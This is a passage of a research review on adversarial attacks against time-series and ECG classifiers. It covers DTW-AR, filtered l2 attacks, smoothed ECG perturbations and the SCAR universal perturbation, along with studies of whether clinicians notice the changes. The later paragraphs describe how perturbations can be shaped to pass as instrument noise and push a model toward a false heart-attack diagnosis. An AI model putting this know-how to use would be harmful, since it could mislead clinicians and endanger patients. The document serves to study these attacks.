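Here d is the difference between two points, and the last entry in the table is the distance. If d is the squared difference, the diagonal path through the table matches each point with the one at the same time and gives the squared Euclidean distance.

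### An attack that may stretch time

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) presents DTW-AR, an attack based on dynamic time warping distance. Recalculating the best matching at every step would be slow, so the attack picks a random matching at the start and keeps it. The distance along that matching can't be lower than the true warping distance, so keeping it within the limit also keeps the true distance within the limit. Different random matchings also yield different altered signals from the same original.

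Belkhouja and colleagues base their main argument against l2 on datasets such as WISDM, a collection of motion-sensor readings. Some signals from different classes were within an l2 distance of 2 of each other, while FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the model on more than 70 per cent of signals. An attack with that budget could therefore produce a genuine example of another activity instead of an adversarial example. They do not state how many pairs were this close, so the overlap may be rare.

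They also prove that a limit on warping distance admits every signal that the same limit on squared Euclidean distance admits, because the diagonal matching is one of the options, and that it admits others too. The proof doesn't establish that the extra signals look similar to the original, since halving every Euclidean distance would also admit more signals. Some random matchings produced signals that looked unlike the original, and the researchers had to exclude the matchings that stretched time most.

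DTW-AR fooled the model it was designed against on every signal. It also fooled most models trained to resist Euclidean attacks, but its objective can reward a large Euclidean distance, so it is built to find signals that such training misses. Training on its altered signals raised accuracy on unaltered heartbeat recordings from 70 to 75 per cent, while each of the l2-based methods lowered accuracy on at least one dataset. This is indirect evidence that the altered signals kept their correct labels, but it doesn't measure whether a person would notice the changes.

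More recent work has returned to l2. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that a single altered point stands out on a curve far more than a single altered pixel does in an image. Their attack concentrates on the segment that best distinguishes the classes. It also filters slow components, such as sudden shifts in level, out of the perturbation because they consider these easy to see. They report l2 distances about 17.4 per cent lower than those of earlier attacks. But they rescale the perturbation after filtering to keep its l2 size the same, so l2 distance can't measure whether the filter made the change harder to see.

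### Clinicians and altered heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve, and clinicians read it for both shape and timing. Warping distance can miss timing differences that matter to a cardiologist looking for an irregular heartbeat. For example, if 1 marks a heartbeat, the regular rhythm 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the irregular one 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 have a warping distance of 0.

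Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, left the signal's timing unchanged and tried to make changes in its shape less obvious. With PGD, the perturbed curve has square steps that no heart would produce. To avoid these steps, they replaced each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours, using windows of 5 to 19 samples, and searched for a smoothed perturbation that fooled a network trained to classify heart rhythms. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74 per cent of the test traces that the network had classified correctly.

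Two specialists then classified the original and altered traces, and on average put both in the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. When asked to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs for each attack, they were right 95 per cent of the time for PGD and 62 per cent for the smoothed version. Both attacks appear to have had the same linf limit of 10, but averaging neighbouring values can also shrink the largest change, so smoothness may not explain the whole difference.

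Han and colleagues call the smoothed traces indistinguishable from the originals, but the heart-rhythm specialist, who had the originals for comparison, picked out 65 of 100. Someone guessing would score that high less than once in 500 attempts.

In *ECGadv* (2019), crowd workers judged changes chosen for smoothness to be less noticeable than changes chosen for a small l2. Three cardiologists labelled 48 shuffled traces and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They noticed small disturbances but thought the recording instrument might have caused them, so a change can be visible without arousing suspicion.

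In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) see this as a weakness for an attacker, because a cardiologist who dismisses the noise still makes the right diagnosis. They looked for a single perturbation that works on many patients' traces and found that the usual limit of 10 microvolts was too small. Their method allows 100 microvolts on some channels and 200 on others, where the heart's signal is stronger. These limits amount to a weighted linf norm, so even a signal with one unit may need weights.

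Jia and Liao also restrict the perturbation to slow, smooth changes below 15 hertz, whereas Gu and colleagues remove slow changes to make an attack less visible. On the model used to develop it, Jia and Liao's attack succeeded on 82 per cent of traces, and 90 per cent of those successes led to a diagnosis of heart attack. They report that cardiologists found changes of this size medically plausible, but they don't give the number of cardiologists or any detection rates.

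The altered trace imitates a raised segment, a recognised sign of a heart attack. A cardiologist who sees only that trace might well agree with the model's diagnosis, which would be wrong because the patient's heart has not changed. Another cardiologist reading the same trace could make the same mistake, but a new recording would probably reveal it.
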